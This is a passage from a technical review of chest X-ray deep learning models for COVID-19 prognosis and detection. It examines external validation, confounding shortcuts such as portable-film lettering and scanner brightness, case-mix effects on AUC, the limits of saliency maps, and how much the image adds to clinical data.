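*Deep Learning With Chest Radiographs for Making Prognoses in Patients With COVID-19* describes a network that used images alone. It was trained on first films from one South Korean hospital, Boramae Medical Center, and validated on a national collection. It predicted acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure, with an AUC of 0.782 (95% confidence interval 0.720 to 0.845). It did less well at predicting whether a patient would need oxygen or would leave hospital within two weeks. This pattern is consistent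 with a network that relies on signs of disease in the lungs, because doctors diagnose ARDS partly from white areas in both lungs, whereas length of stay also depends on a hospital's discharge rules. It is also consistent with a network that relies on signs that a film was taken at the bedside, since patients close to lung failure are often too ill to stand.

Another Korean study, *Development and Validation of a Multimodal-Based Prognosis and Intervention Prediction Model*, used data on 2,282 patients from 13 medical centres. An existing algorithm checked each patient's first film for ten common abnormalities, and a random forest combined its outputs with clinical data to predict intensive care, death and several treatments. Lettering on a film is unlikely to affect such a model, because the random forest receives only the ten findings from the film. Hospitals' different rules for admitting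 patients to intensive care would still affect the outcomes it learned from.

A study with many hospitals can still lack external validation, because randomly splitting the patients puts every hospital in both the training and the test data. Testing on each hospital in turn, after training on the others, avoids this. Researchers in Italy did this with 820 patients from six hospitals, using models that classified cases as severe or mild from X-rays and clinical data. They also tested the models on random splits of the same patients, and found the results promising in both tests. Comparing the two tests is useful because a large gap would show how much a model gains from training on X-rays from the hospital where it is tested.

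AUCs in the middle to high 0.70s are common in the wider literature. *Prognosis of COVID-19 using Artificial Intelligence* (Motamedian, Mohaghegh and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies that used chest X-rays or CT scans and found an AUC of 0.76 for death and 0.77 for the need for ventilation, each based on four studies. The New York and Chicago image networks had similar AUCs. Because each team trained at its own hospitals, these similar results are evidence that the method works in more than one place, but not that a single trained model would work in all of them.

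Some published results are far above this range. Motamedian and colleagues report that one group of researchers achieved AUCs of 0.98 for ventilation and 0.99 for death. Another group achieved 0.76 and 0.72 with the same numbers of X-rays (1,508 and 1,513), which suggests that both used the same data. If so, the whole difference comes from how the models were trained and tested, and the higher figures would need to be confirmed at another hospital before anyone relied on them.

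### Severe lung infection at four sources

Researchers have tested networks that detect severe disease more thoroughly on films from other hospitals than they have tested prognosis models. In *Detection of Severe Lung Infection on Chest Radiographs of COVID-19 Patients*, Sobiecki, Hadjiiski and colleagues (2024) trained networks to recognise films that doctors had rated severe, meaning that more than four lung zones had white areas. The networks did not predict patients' outcomes.

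To limit shortcuts, the team used a first network to outline the lungs and a program to set everything outside them to black. The program then gave the lungs in every film the same average brightness and adjusted the contrast to a standard value for each type of detector. The films came from MIDRC, a large American collection; the Brescia hospital whose films Signoroni and colleagues had used; a hospital in Spain; and the University of Michigan. The team used the Michigan films, 250 from 235 patients, only for testing.

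| Network | Training films | AUC, MIDRC | AUC, Brescia | AUC, Spain | AUC, Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | MIDRC | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Smaller | MIDRC, Brescia and Spain | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Larger | MIDRC and Brescia | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Larger | MIDRC, Brescia and Spain | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

In the first row, three of the four test sets are external, and the AUC falls by at most 0.02. The larger network did better at Michigan than on films from the sources it had trained on. Adding Spanish films to its training data raised its AUC on the Spanish test films from 0.79 to 0.84 but did not change its AUC at Michigan. The network evidently learned something specific to the Spanish films, which might be how the hospital stored them (as compressed JPG files) or how its radiologist rated severity. There were only 83 Spanish test films, 15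 of them severe, so the increase may also be partly due to chance.

These results support the view that networks can measure visible lung disease across hospitals and countries, but they are averages over five training runs with favourable settings. When the team trained the smaller network on MIDRC films in batches of 64 instead of 16, its AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79 on the MIDRC test films, but from 0.80 to 0.62 on the Spanish films and from 0.80 to 0.71 at Michigan. Two networks with similar accuracy on films from their training source can therefore differ greatly in accuracy at other hospitals, even if both are given only the lungs.

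### Detection models at new sites and on later patients

The detection networks of DeGrave and colleagues lost half of their performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Later detection studies, which took infected and uninfected patients from the same hospitals, show that the loss can be smaller.

*A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (Zhang, Tie and colleagues, 2022) describes a detection model trained on 17,537 films from Henry Ford Health in Detroit, a single health system with five hospitals. Positive and negative patients' films came from the same months in 2020, so a network could not separate them by source or period. The model's AUC was 0.82 on later patients from Detroit, 0.81 on patients from 11 Spanish hospitals, 0.82 in Wisconsin and 0.79 on films from MIDRC.

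The X-ray machines were quite different between sites. Carestream made 53% of the machines used for the Detroit training films, while Philips made 85% of those used in Wisconsin. The team used the same cut-off for a positive result at every site, and the model detected 45% to 52% of infected patients and correctly classed 91% to 95% of the others as negative. So both the level of the model's scores and its ranking of patients carried over to the new sites.

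Zhang and colleagues then trained the model on smaller samples. As the number of patients rose from 100 to 2,000, the AUC in Detroit rose from 0.73 to 0.81. The AUCs at the other three sources rose by about the same amount, from 0.70–0.73 to 0.77–0.80. If the model had mainly learned features of Detroit's equipment from the additional X-rays, the AUC there should have risen more than the others.

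In the study, a separate program removed films without visible abnormalities from both the training and the test data. Many infected patients have clear lungs, so the model would probably be less accurate across all patients who come to a hospital.

*A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray Artificial* (2021) followed the use of a COVID-19 detection model across 12 US hospitals. Before launch, the model's AUC was 0.80 on later patients, 0.76 at Indiana University and 0.72 at Emory University. In live use, infected patients scored higher on average than uninfected ones, but their median score was only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

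A model's accuracy can fall even within a single institution. Shenouda, Flerlage and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, tested a detection model on a second set of 5,893 patients at the University of Chicago. Its AUC had been 0.76 on the original test set of 1,972 patients. On the second set it was 0.67, a loss of about a third of its performance above chance, although the films came from the same institution and the team had prepared them in the same way.

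The second set ran until January 2022, so it included new variants and vaccinated patients. Shenouda and colleagues tested these explanations in turn:

| Patients compared | AUC, original test set | AUC, second test set |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Films from the same dates | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Unvaccinated patients only | 0.76 | 0.67 |

Neither restriction narrowed the gap. A change in the mix of machines was not the cause either, because the second set's AUC was nearly the same for radiographs from portable machines (0.68) and fixed machines (0.69). The team also scored both sets with Li and colleagues' PXS score and found no significant difference in how diseased the lungs looked.

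Shenouda and colleagues suggested that the model had overfitted and that the original split into training and test patients might have been lucky. Alternatively, the two datasets may have contained different kinds of patient. The original dataset already held 9,860 patients from the first year of the pandemic, so the 1,737 patients from the same period in the second set were presumably people the first collection had missed. They may have differed in ways the records do not show. The model gave more of them scores near the middle of the range, which suggests that their films were less clear-cut.

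In the Chicago result, the AUC dropped by 0.09 even though the machines and lettering were largely unchanged. A similar drop when a prognosis model is used at another hospital is therefore not enough to show that the hospital's machines or lettering caused it.

### Why accuracy can fall without a shortcut

Case mix alone can lower the AUC a great deal, even if a model gives every patient exactly the right risk of death. Suppose two hospitals use such a model. At Hospital C, half of the 1,000 patients have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk. Hospital D sends its mildest cases home and its most serious ones to a specialist centre, so half of its 1,000 patients have a 25% risk and half have a 35% risk. At each hospital 300 patients die, but the model's AUC is about 0.74 at Hospital C and 0.56 at Hospital D.

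At C, the higher-risk group contains 250 of the 300 patients who die and 250 of the 700 who survive:

AUC at C = 0.5 + (0.83 − 0.36) / 2 = 0.74

At D, it contains 175 of the 300 who die and 325 of the 700 who survive:

AUC at D = 0.5 + (0.58 − 0.46) / 2 = 0.56

The model is equally good at both hospitals, but D's patients are more alike and therefore harder to rank. A team that developed the model at C and tested it at D might wrongly attribute the drop in accuracy to the model having learned the typeface on C's X-rays. A mediocre model can also appear to improve when tested at a hospital with a wider range of patients.

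Researchers can check whether case mix explains the fall in AUC by using the predicted risks at the new hospital to calculate the AUC the model would have if all those risks were correct. At D, that figure is 0.56. If the measured AUC is also about 0.56, case mix explains the fall. If it is much lower, the model's predictions are less accurate there than at the original hospital.

Changes in treatment can also reduce accuracy, because they alter the link between lung disease and outcome. If doctors begin giving an effective drug to the patients with the most diseased lungs, those patients will die less often, and even a model that measures lung disease perfectly will predict death less well than before. Vaccination could have a similar effect if it reduced the risk of death for patients whose first X-rays looked equally bad. Shenouda and colleagues could largely rule out vaccination as the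 cause of their model's decline, but they studied detection. The time between training and testing probably matters more for prognosis, because the outcome itself depends on immunity and treatment.

The definition of the outcome may also vary between hospitals. Some hospitals intubated COVID-19 patients early and others waited, and a hospital with no free intensive care beds could not admit patients whom other hospitals would have admitted. A model trained on one hospital's decisions may appear to fail at another, even if it predicts equally well how ill the patients will become. Death is less affected by this problem than intubation or admission, although it still depends on the care patients receive.

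### Why accuracy can hold with one

A shortcut fails at a new hospital only if the hospital's practices differ. The view-only model described earlier would keep its AUC of 0.70 at any hospital with similar patients where staff take bedside films for the same reasons. Repeated external validation at such hospitals would not show that the model's predictions were based on the lungs.

Before the pandemic, Zech and colleagues noted that a pneumonia network might learn to give higher scores to X-rays taken with portable scanners. They also noted that models that exploit common medical practice "may even generalize well but ultimately have limited clinical utility".

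A model's predicted risks can also be badly wrong at a new hospital even when its AUC changes little. The network that Zech and colleagues trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 there and 0.717 on the NIH films. But its calibration slope on the NIH films, which should be 1, was 0.047, so large differences in predicted risk corresponded to tiny differences in how often pneumonia occurred. When they trained on NIH films and tested at Mount Sinai, the slope was 10.4. A prognosis model with calibration this poor would have to be recalibrated at the new hospital before being used to decide who needs a bed, even if it ranked the patients fairly well.

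An external hospital is most informative when the suspected shortcut cannot work there. All inpatients at King's College Hospital had portable films, so a prognosis model that relied on recognising such films would lose its advantage there. A model that relied on the appearance of the lungs would keep most of its accuracy if the patients were otherwise similar. To test for reliance on lettering or equipment, researchers would instead need hospitals with different machines but similar patients and similar rules for intensive care.

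## Which parts of the image drive the prediction

Testing a model at another hospital can reveal a loss of accuracy, but not which part of the image caused it. To find out, researchers map the areas that influence a prediction, hide the lungs or everything around them, edit one feature at a time, or check whether the network's internal features can be used to identify the hospital. Any of these tests can miss a shortcut or suggest one that the model does not use. Researchers usually choose saliency maps, which often look as plausible when a prediction is wrong as when it is right. Bae, Kapse and colleagues (2021) cropped X-rays to the lungs and still predicted mechanical ventilation and death with an AUC of 0.75 (*Predicting Mechanical Ventilation and Mortality in COVID-19 Using Radiomics and Deep Learning*), but they tested the model only on patients from the two hospitals that supplied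 its training data.

| Test | Result that suggests a shortcut | How it can miss one | How it can raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | The map highlights lettering, borders or tubes | The shortcut is in the brightness or texture of the lungs | The highlighted area has little effect on accuracy |
| Keeping only the lungs | Accuracy falls | Lung pixels also carry traces of the machine | The heart and chest wall carry real information |
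| Removing the lungs | Accuracy stays well above chance | The shortcut was in the part removed | The heart and chest wall carry real information |
| Erasing or swapping a feature | The prediction changes more than after a control edit | Another clue supplies the same information | The edit leaves marks unlike anything in the training films |
| Training a second network on the first one's features | It identifies the hospital or the view | The information is in a form the second network cannot extract | The features contain the information but the prediction does not depend on it |

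### How a saliency map is made

The later layers of a convolutional network describe the film as a coarse grid. In the DenseNet-121 that Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained to recognise findings on chest X-rays, the grid had 10 × 10 squares with 1,024 numbers in each. To produce a score z, the network averages each of the 1,024 numbers over the grid, multiplies the averages by weights, and adds the results to a constant b. A class activation map applies the same weights inside each square instead:

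M(u, v) = Σ wₖ Aₖ(u, v)

Here Aₖ(u, v) is the k-th number in the square at position (u, v), and wₖ is its weight. The average of M over all the squares is z − b, so the map shows how much each square added to the score. Grad-CAM, a popular method, gives the same map for networks of this kind but keeps only the positive values.

A highlight on a lung shows roughly where the evidence for a prediction lies, but not what that evidence is. On an X-ray image 320 pixels wide, each square of the map covers 32 × 32 pixels, and its values also depend on pixels well beyond its borders. Haze in the lung, a monitoring lead lying across the chest or the machine's contrast setting could each highlight the same square.

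Other methods alter parts of the film and record how the prediction changes. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) applied one such method, SHAP, to networks that recognise findings such as an enlarged heart. On one film, the SHAP map highlighted a pacemaker as well as the heart, a shortcut that a reader can spot. But on films with the lungs hidden, the maps highlighted areas near the edge for no visible reason. Sourget and colleagues also warned that SHAP explains one film at a time, so it may not reveal noise that a scanner adds to every film.

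### Maps for right and wrong predictions

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether maps reveal a network's mistakes at a new hospital. They trained the DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, a different type of network, on ChestX-ray14. They tested both on 25,554 films from the same American hospital, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. The networks predicted findings such as pneumonia and fluid around the lungs, not COVID-19 or patients' outcomes.

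Radiologists outlined 520 findings on the Stanford films. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with the DenseNet and 38.1% with the transformer. When other radiologists marked the most representative point of each finding, 88.8% of their points fell inside the outline.

To measure how plausible a map looked, the team compared the share of its highlighting inside the chest with the share of the image that the chest occupies:

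enrichment = (share of highlighting inside the chest) / (share of image area inside the chest)

Enrichment is the chest's share of the highlighting divided by its share of the image, so it is 1.6 if the chest takes up 60% of the image and contains 96% of the highlighting. The DenseNet's typical enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong findings. Enrichment's AUC for distinguishing correct findings from wrong ones was 0.48 at the training hospital, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The network's confidence did better at all three, with AUCs of 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69.

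Combining enrichment with confidence did not help. It made results worse in Hanoi, because the DenseNet's findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the training hospital but less often wrong in Hanoi. Of the findings the DenseNet reported in Hanoi, 56.6% were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, and keeping only the half with the most chest-centred maps reduced it to 50.3%.

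The study is evidence against showing a doctor a map as reassurance that a particular prediction is sound. It does not measure how well maps detect shortcuts, because a wrong finding can have other causes. The labels at the training hospital came from written reports and contain errors, but panels of radiologists labelled the films at the other sites.

Earlier researchers found that some types of map barely change when random numbers replace the network's trained weights, so these maps cannot show what the network has learned. Grad-CAM passed this check in the study by Chapagai and colleagues. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, describes another check, in which researchers erase the areas a map ranks highest and retrain the network. If the map is right, accuracy should fall sharply. For several methods, erasing those areas reduced accuracy little more than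 erasing random ones.

Saliency maps sometimes give good reason to suspect that a model relies on features other than disease. *Generalization Challenges in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Detection from Chest X-rays* describes a network that distinguished drug-resistant from drug-sensitive tuberculosis with an AUC of 0.79 in cross-validation but 0.65 on films from a country left out of training. Its Grad-CAM maps overlapped little with the lesions that radiologists had marked, and a network of the same design could identify a film's country of origin.

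The next step would be to correct the network until its maps look right. Pfeuffer, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, describe a process for detecting viral pneumonia in which doctors inspect the maps and their feedback changes the training. But Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, found that networks with better maps are not reliably more accurate.

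Viviano and colleagues began with artificial images containing one or two crosses, which a network had to count. In the training images, a small box sat in one bottom corner when there was one cross and in the other when there were two. In the test images, the corners were reversed. An ordinary network relied entirely on the box, and its AUC on the test images was 0. The team trained another network on images in which they had shuffled every pixel outside the crosses, so it could not learn to use the box. It did well on the test images, yet its saliency maps still highlighted the box. Anyone judging by the maps would have wrongly concluded that this network used the box as a shortcut.

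The team then built two detection tasks from real medical images. Disease was linked to hospital in one task and to view in the other, and the team changed these links in the test data. Training the networks to ignore everything outside a region marked by experts improved accuracy on the changed data. But the networks whose maps best matched the experts' regions were not consistently the most accurate. Viviano and colleagues concluded that the cause of poor accuracy elsewhere "may not always be spatially defined".

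### Lung pixels also record the machine

Exposure, contrast and image processing affect the whole film, including the lungs. Suppose a hospital's fixed machine shows clear lungs with an average brightness of 0.30 and hazy lungs with 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its mobile machine makes every film 0.10 brighter. A network that relies on average lung brightness will give clear lungs on the mobile machine the same risk as hazy lungs on the fixed one. Both saliency maps will be centred on the lungs, so they won't reveal the mistake. If staff use the mobile machine mainly for the sickest patients, the mistake will improve the network's accuracy at that hospital.

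*A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* trained the same network to detect COVID-19 using different combinations of films from two institutions and three manufacturers. The network worked across institutions when the machines had the same type of response function, which converts the amount of X-rays reaching the detector into pixel brightness, but not across machines with different types. The response function mattered more than the institution or the manufacturer's image processing, and neither cropping nor a map would reveal its effect.

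Another detection study shows that a network can fail badly even when its images contain little besides the chest. For *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues used 655 films of COVID-19 patients and 1,069 pre-pandemic films of patients with other kinds of pneumonia. They avoided children's films and images copied from publications. To remove dates, letters and arrows, they used a program that found the lungs and cropped each film to a rectangle around them. They then trained a network on films from one source for each disease.

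| COVID-19 films for training | Other pneumonia films for training | AUC, new films from the same sources | AUC, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannover, Germany | National Institutes of Health, US | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Valencia region, Spain | PadChest, from the same region | 0.96 | 0.63 |

An AUC of 1.00 is suspicious, because radiologists cannot separate COVID-19 from other pneumonia perfectly on an X-ray. The network probably recognised the source instead, and the AUC of 0.38 means that it ranked patients from new sources worse than guessing. Source and disease matched perfectly in the training data, as in the experiments of DeGrave and colleagues, which gave the network more reason to learn the source than a prognosis model would have. Cropping also left posture visible, and the team had chosen each COVID-19 patient's films from the most severe stage of illness, when patients are more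 likely to be lying down.

Ben Ahmed and colleagues then fine-tuned the first network on 80 films from each of two new sources, which improved its accuracy on films from those sources. They made Grad-CAM maps to see whether the network now relied on the lungs, but found the results inconclusive. When the paper mentions networks that rely on areas outside the lungs, it is describing DeGrave and colleagues' findings.

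### Hiding the lungs, or everything else

If a network can predict the label from an X-ray with the lungs removed, the rest of the image must contain information about the label. Maguolo and Nanni used this test on COVID-19 detection data. Sourget and colleagues ran a fuller version on 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, covering five findings, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. They trained separate networks on whole X-rays, on the lungs alone and on X-rays with the lungs removed. They isolated or removed the lungs by cutting along either their outline or a rectangle around them.

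The networks still had an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia, the lowest of any finding, when the whole rectangle around the lungs was blacked out in both training and testing. A regression that used only birth year, sex and view had an AUC of 0.60 for pneumonia, so those three facts alone do not explain the result. A radiology resident who examined films with the lungs hidden found only 2 of the 35 abnormalities present, so the networks evidently used information that doctors do not.

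The networks trained on whole films were more accurate on films without lungs than on lungs alone, where they were close to guessing for three of the five findings. Lungs cut out against a black background look like nothing in their training data, so this result doesn't show that they ignored the lungs. Accuracy rose considerably when the team kept the whole rectangle around the lungs, which includes the heart and the space where fluid collects, and also has fewer unnatural edges. The team also trained a separate network on each kind of image, which avoids the problem of testing networks on kinds of images they weren't trained on.

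Even then, a model may be able to predict the label from the mask itself. In a parallel experiment on eye photographs, Sourget and colleagues kept only the optic disc, which doctors examine for glaucoma, and slightly enlarged the visible area in the eyes with glaucoma. The AUC rose to 1.0 because the network could separate the two groups by the size of that area. Lung masks could cause a similar problem. Dense pneumonia can hide the edge of a lung, so a program may draw a smaller outline for the sickest patients, and the shape alone would then indicate severity.

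A model that loses accuracy when it is given only the lungs is also hard to interpret, because much of the area outside them is relevant to prognosis. An enlarged heart can be a sign of heart failure. The soft tissue around the ribs shows a patient's build, and obesity raises the risk of severe COVID-19. Fluid can collect in the space around the lungs, which a tight outline may exclude. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025), a study of findings other than COVID-19, tight masks lowered the F1 score for both network designs, and masks with a wider margin recovered part of the loss.

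Suppose a prognosis model has an AUC of 0.76 on whole films and 0.71 on the lungs alone. The difference of 0.05 could come from lettering or from the heart. Researchers could train more models, adding back the heart, then the chest wall, then the borders, and measure the AUC each time. If adding the heart recovered most of the difference, lettering at the border would be an unlikely explanation. The model could still be relying on the X-ray view, because the heart looks larger on an AP film.

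The severity network of Signoroni and colleagues performed no worse when a mask hid everything outside the lungs, but a network trained to predict death might depend much more on the area outside them.

### Editing one feature at a time

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a particular feature by erasing or swapping that feature and measuring the change in the score z. DeGrave and colleagues did this with laterality markers, using random patches as a control. According to Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations, filling erased areas with one fixed value can distort the results, so later methods use replacements that look more like real images. Viviano and colleagues shuffled the pixels, which destroys the shapes but keeps the overall brightness.

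An edit can also have no effect even though the network uses a shortcut. Suppose that the lettering and the fine texture each identify Hospital A, and that the network adds 2 to z if it finds either one. Erasing the lettering doesn't change z, because the texture is still there. Someone relying on this test would conclude that the network ignores the lettering, even though detecting the hospital still multiplies the predicted odds of a bad outcome by about seven (e² ≈ 7.4).

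Researchers can sometimes avoid editing images by comparing patients who already differ in the suspected feature. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues did this with chest drains. Two students marked drains on films from CheXpert until they had 300 films of collapsed lungs with drains. The team then tested a network on collapsed lungs with and without drains, using the same 300 negative films for both tests. The AUC was 0.08 higher with drains on CheXpert, where the network had trained. It was 0.16 higher on ChestX-ray14 (0.81 against 0.66 after rounding), so the shortcut also worked on films from another hospital. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 films narrowed the gap on CheXpert only slightly.

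Patients with drains may also differ in how much of the lung has collapsed, so the drain may not explain the whole gap. The same comparison for prognosis would be of AUC in patients with and without visible leads or oxygen tubing. It would have the same weakness, because sicker patients have more equipment attached.

### What a second network can recover

A network trained to predict death may also have learned to recognise the hospital or the X-ray view. To check, researchers leave its weights unchanged, record the features it produces for each film, and train a second, usually very simple, network to identify the hospital or view from those features. If the second network succeeds on new films, the first network's features contain that information.

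This does not mean that the prediction depends on it. Suppose there are only two features, with h₁ measuring haze and h₂ the brightness typical of one hospital, and that

z = 2h₁ + 0h₂ + b

The second network can identify the hospital perfectly from h₂, but h₂ has no effect on z. Many features also come from pre-training, before the network was trained on any outcomes. Researchers can control for this by running the test before and after fine-tuning on outcomes. If the hospital becomes easier to identify afterwards, information about the hospital probably helped the network predict outcomes. Researchers should also compare patients with equally diseased lungs, because the second network may otherwise identify a hospital from how ill its patients are.

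Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues similarly plotted the features of their network for detecting collapsed lungs in two dimensions. Many films from the same dataset lay closer together than films with the same diagnosis from different datasets. Such plots should be interpreted with caution. In the eye experiment, hiding the optic disc greatly reduced the network's accuracy, yet photographs with and without the disc had nearly identical features, with a similarity of 0.97 out of 1.

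### A prognosis study with the artefacts removed

Bae and colleagues tried to make their prognosis models use only the lungs. They had 530 chest X-rays from 515 COVID-19 patients, 346 at Stony Brook University Hospital in New York and 169 at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey. All the X-rays came from each patient's first day of X-ray imaging, and the team excluded patients who already had a breathing tube. Later, 205 patients needed a ventilator and 158 died.

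The team outlined the lungs by hand on 100 films, leaving out the heart, and separately outlined artefacts such as leads and pacemakers. They trained one network to find the lungs and another to find the artefacts, ran both on the remaining films, and checked and corrected every outline.

Films from the two hospitals also differed in brightness. To reduce this difference, the team calculated an average brightness distribution from 80 Stony Brook films and adjusted every film to match it:

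new brightness = R⁻¹(F(v))

F(v) is the share of the film's pixels that are no brighter than v, and R is the same function for the average film. A pixel brighter than 70% of the pixels in its own film gets the brightness at the 70th percentile of the average film.

The team compared three ways of predicting the outcomes. Radiologists scored each of six lung zones from 0 to 2. A program used fixed formulas to calculate 143 measures of texture and brightness, called radiomic features, from the lungs, excluding artefacts. The team also trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on segmented films cropped tightly around the lungs.

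| Input | AUC, ventilation | AUC, death |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' scores | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Radiomic features, original brightness | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Radiomic features, matched brightness | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Network, original brightness | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Network, matched brightness | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Network and radiomic features, matched brightness | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Radiomic features, radiologists' scores, age and sex, original brightness | 0.77 | 0.83 |
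| Radiomic features, radiologists' scores, age and sex, matched brightness | 0.79 | 0.80 |

These figures support the view that prognosis models can base their predictions on the lungs. With most of the image outside the lungs removed, the network did about as well as the whole-film networks in New York and Chicago, though on different patients and outcomes. But Bae and colleagues did not report results with the artefacts left in, so it is unclear how much accuracy the artefacts would have added.

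Matching the brightness of the hospitals' images raised the network's AUC for both outcomes, which suggests that the network had not gained much from the difference in brightness. The evidence is weak because the confidence intervals overlap and matching leaves much of the fine texture in place. Before matching, the radiomic model for death used a single feature, which measures how closely pixels resemble their neighbours. This feature became less useful after matching, perhaps because it had partly reflected the hospital or because matching removed some of the signs of disease.

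The team also made class activation maps. A radiologist noted that the strongest highlights lay over dense white areas in patients who later needed a ventilator, and that the highlights on all the maps were mostly within the lungs. The team had already cropped the films to the lungs, so the maps could highlight little else.

All the AUCs come from cross-validation on patients pooled from both hospitals. Bae and colleagues did not report results for each hospital separately or train at one and test at the other, so some of the accuracy could come from differences in outcomes between Stony Brook and Newark.

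## What the image adds to age, vital signs and blood tests

A prognosis model that ignores every artefact on an X-ray may still rely on features other than pneumonia. The film also shows heart size, calcium in the aorta, the curve of the spine and the fat around the chest. A network can use these to estimate a patient's age, sex, build and chronic illnesses. Those factors affect the risk of dying from COVID-19 almost everywhere, so a model that relied on them could do well at new hospitals, but a hospital usually has this information on file already. In *Use of machine learning to assess the prognostic utility of radiomic features* (Sun, Salerno and colleagues, 2023), adding image features to the clinical data of 3,310 patients in Michigan improved predictions of death only slightly.

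### Chronic illness on the film

Pyrros, Rodriguez Fernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of a deep learning, value-based care model to predict mortality*, built a prognosis model on estimates of chronic illness. They first trained a network on 14,121 PA chest X-rays taken between 2010 and 2019 at an outpatient practice in suburban Illinois. The network estimated each patient's age, sex, six chronic conditions and risk adjustment factor (RAF). Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, uses the RAF to set payments, and pays about 10% more for a score of 1.1 than for the average score of 1. The RAF adds up weights for a patient's diagnoses, age and sex, but the team left out the parts that depend on age and sex.

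They then ran the network on chest X-rays from 413 COVID-19 outpatients at the same practice, 4 of whom died, and 487 COVID-19 hospital patients at the University of Illinois Chicago, 58 of whom died.

| Estimated from the film | AUC, outpatients | AUC, hospital patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Morbid obesity | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Vascular disease | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease | 0.85 | 0.71 |
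| Heart failure | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Diabetes with complications | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The team fitted a logistic regression to the network's outputs for the hospital patients to predict death. The final version used the estimated RAF, sex, heart failure, diabetes and chronic lung disease, and had an AUC of 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.82). It would probably do a little worse on new patients, because it was fitted to the same patients it was tested on.

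The abstract gives a higher AUC, 0.84, for both groups together, which Pyrros and colleagues took as a sign that the model generalises. Pooling alone can explain the increase. Of all the pairs of a patient who died and one who survived, 51.0% come from the same group, and in 45.7% the patient who died was in hospital and the survivor was an outpatient. If the model ranked every hospital patient above every outpatient and was no better than before within each group, then

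pooled AUC = 0.457 + 0.510 × 0.76 = 0.84

The two groups' films also differed. The outpatients had PA films, while nearly all the hospital patients had portable AP films with the words "PORTABLE" and "UPRIGHT" in the top corners. The team added similar lettering to the outpatients' films, and none of the network's outputs changed significantly. When they covered small squares of each film in turn, they found that the estimated RAF depended mostly on the heart and aorta, and the diabetes estimate on soft tissue around the neck, armpits and upper abdomen. The AP view makes the heart look larger, so it may have raised the hospital patients' scores as a group. But it cannot explain much of the AUC of 0.76 within that group, because nearly all of those patients had AP films.

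That AUC is about the same as those of the New York and Chicago networks, which were trained on COVID-19 patients' outcomes. An image-only AUC of about 0.75 is therefore weak evidence that a network measures pneumonia. Age alone can give an AUC that high. *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults* reports an AUC of 0.76 for predicting death from age in 411 patients, and the same AUC for predicting deterioration from the oxygen level on arrival.

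The Illinois network may still have responded to pneumonia. Heart failure can fill the lungs with fluid, which looks pale on an X-ray, as pneumonia does, so a network that had never seen COVID-19 might mistake the infection for heart failure or general ill health. In the hospital patients, its estimated RAF had a correlation of only 0.36 with the recorded RAF, so other factors could have influenced the estimate. Pyrros and colleagues had the patients' recorded ages and diagnoses but did not report how well these predicted death, so it is unclear whether the X-ray added anything to the record.

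Hidden predictors of this kind also appear outside COVID-19. Gok, Cavus and colleagues (2025), in *Mortality Prediction from Patient's First Day PAAC Radiograph*, predicted death in intensive-care patients without COVID-19, with an AUC of 0.88 on 100 test patients. The ten measurements in their model included heart enlargement and the sideways curve of the spine, neither of which is a sign of acute lung disease.

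### How to measure the gain

Incremental value is the accuracy that the image adds to a prediction from age, vital signs and blood tests. To measure it, researchers fit one model to the clinical data alone and another that also includes the image score, then compare the two on the same held-out patients. The patients must be the same because a difference in case mix alone can change an AUC by more than the image is likely to.

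A high AUC for the image alone says little about the gain. Suppose that the clinical score and the image score each follow a bell curve among patients who die and another, equally wide, among survivors. Let d₁ be the distance between the two averages for the clinical score, in standard deviations, and d₂ the same distance for the image score. Let r be the correlation between the scores within each group. The best combination of the two scores then separates the groups by a distance d, where

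d² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r d₁d₂) / (1 − r²)

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a clinical model with an AUC of 0.80, the formulas give these results:

| AUC of the image alone | Correlation with the clinical score | AUC of both together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0.82 |

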